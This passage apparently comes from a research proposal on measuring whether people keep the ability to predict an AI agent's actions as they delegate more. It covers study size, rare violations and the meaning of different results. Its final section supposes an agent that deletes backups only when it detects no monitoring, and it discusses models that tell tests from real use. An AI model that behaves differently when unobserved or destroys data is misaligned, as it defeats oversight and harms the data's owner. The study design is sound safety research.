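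Some delay is reasonable. Suppose someone has seen the agent succeed at 90 of 100 jobs with a certain kind of record, but at only 10 of 20 after the update. If she assumes that the agent hasn't changed and counts all 120 jobs equally, she should still expect it to succeed 83% of the time. To recover faster, she has to suspect an update and give the old jobs less weight. The participants studied by Biswas and colleagues moved their beliefs only about half as far as the standard formula prescribed, even when the system's accuracy stayed the same throughout a task. Recovery after an unannounced change could be even slower.

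Researchers should continue testing after people seem to have recovered from a surprise, because it may make them careful only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people dealt with a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

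### How many people the study needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall from 70% to 60% correct between two groups. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size. If every prediction were independent, each group would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353 predictions

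The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Predictions by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at this than others. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no more alike than two strangers' to 1 for identical. With 20 predictions per person and a correlation of 0.05, researchers have to multiply the number of predictions by the design effect:

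design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

That gives about 688 predictions, or 35 people per group. Asking each person for 40 predictions instead would reduce the group size only to 27, because each extra prediction by the same person adds less information than the last.

Each group needs at least 35 people. That number assumes a correlation of 0.05, which is a guess. If a pilot study found 0.2, each group would need 85. Comparing all three groups with one another creates three chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises 35 to 46. To still have 46 if a quarter of the participants drop out over six weeks, the researchers would have to recruit 62 per group, or 186 in total.

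The calculation also treats the 20 recorded runs as if they represented all the agent's work. If three of them happen to involve foreign addresses, the result may depend on which group knows most about foreign addresses. Researchers could prepare ten sets of 20 runs, give each set to some people in every group, and check whether the difference between groups appears in most sets.

#### Why rare violations need far more data

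Suppose the agent deletes a customer with a current contract in one run out of 1,000. A set of 20 runs then has a 98% chance of containing no such deletion. To detect a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of these deletions that people foresee, the researchers need each group to make about 353 forecasts of runs that contain one. If they picked runs at random, each group would have to make about 353,000 forecasts, which would take about 17,650 people making 20 forecasts each, before allowing for correlated answers.

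Choosing runs so that half of them contain a violation makes the test feasible, but it also makes the results look much better than they would in ordinary work. Someone who foresees 80% of the violations and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other runs is right 85% of the time in such a test. In 100,000 ordinary runs, 100 of which contain a violation, the same person would foresee 80 of them and give 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the warnings would be right.

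A test with many violations also can't show whether people know how rare violations are in ordinary runs. For that, researchers have to ask participants to estimate the number of violations in 10,000 ordinary runs, and also find the true rate. Distinguishing a rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000, with the same false-positive risk and power, takes about 23,500 runs of each version of the agent. The agent can do these runs unsupervised, so they mostly take computing time.

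### What different results would imply

Two additions near the end would make the results more useful. For the last set of forecasts, half of each group would get a tool, such as the agent's explanation of its plan or a trial run on a small copy of the database. Everyone would then choose how much to oversee the agent on a final job and would earn a bonus if the database ended up clean.

| Result | Likely meaning | Effect on concern about losing control |
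|---|---|---|
| Skill and confidence fall together | People get worse at predicting the agent and notice it | Raises it somewhat, because people still have a reason to keep or restore approvals |
| Skill falls but confidence holds | People don't notice that they have got worse | Raises it most, because nothing prompts them to take permissions back |
| Average skill rises while rare-event prediction worsens | People learn the routine and start to overlook exceptions | Raises it for serious harms, which the better average would hide |
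| Skill holds | Six weeks of less oversight don't reduce foresight for this agent | Lowers it for similar agents and jobs |
| Tools restore skill | People had lacked information, and the tool supplies it | Lowers it if the tool also works for rare harms and people go on using it |
| People know they cannot predict and delegate anyway | They want to save time, or rely on backups and other limits | Raises it if those limits are weak, and better forecasts alone won't help |

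Existing evidence gives some reason to expect people to stay confident even when their skill is poor. In 79% of the cases where participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to deal with a hidden fault, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Showing them their results halfway through didn't noticeably improve how well their confidence matched their success. But the study was a single laboratory session with the same form of oversight throughout, so it can't show whether handing over more work causes the mismatch.

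The same researchers also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom knew they weren't checking enough. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Someone like this might accurately forecast a bad result and still let the agent run alone. The final choice in the study would show this, especially if some jobs had backups and others didn't, because letting the agent run despite expecting a bad result makes sense when any damage is easy to undo.

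A tool could also make predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations from specially trained models helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones. Researchers should therefore report results separately for people who predicted well without the tool and those who predicted badly, and check whether the tool raised confidence more than skill.

### What would count against the concern

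Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. The study would test a related claim, one of the four premises behind the worry about staged handover, that people anticipate an agent less well as they hand over more. Several results would count against that claim:

- People who get only results predict the shared runs about as well as people who approve every action.
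- The gap between the groups doesn't grow when the agent has more freedom.
- People in all groups adjust to the new version of the agent within a few jobs.
- When people start to predict some kind of job badly, their confidence falls and they choose closer oversight for it.

Researchers should decide beforehand what "about as well" means, and failing to find a difference isn't enough to show it. With 35 people per group, even a study that found no difference couldn't rule out a fall of almost seven percentage points. To rule out a fall of more than five points, the study would need about 102 people per group, assuming there was really no difference. Reassuring the office manager that her skill will hold therefore takes about three times as many people as detecting a ten-point fall.

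Even a convincing result would have limits. Six weeks may be too short for people to lose knowledge they built up over years. Participants would also have less at stake than a manager whose own customers are in the database. And an agent that cleans records may be easier to predict than one that negotiates contracts.

### Agents that act differently when observed

The hardest limit to remove is that every recorded run is observed. Suppose an agent never touches the backups on a test copy but deletes them in one in 1,000 real jobs, where it finds no sign of monitoring. Participants who gave a 0% chance of deletion would get a perfect score in the study, but a manager who relied on their forecasts would underestimate the risk to her own database. More participants wouldn't help, because they would all be forecasting the same good behaviour. Some models may be able to tell tests from real use.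 OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, when asked, could do this for almost all of the company's standard tests.

Researchers could reduce the problem by using recordings of real work, with the owners' permission. They could also build an agent that breaks a rule only when a file says monitoring is off, and see whether participants who have read that file raise their forecasts of a violation. But a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might respond to a trigger the researchers didn't think to include.

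A bad result would therefore generalize better than a good one to agents that hide what they do. If people can't predict an agent that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, they will probably do no better with one that hides its behavior. But accurate predictions of the well-behaved agent would be little evidence that people could predict the other kind.
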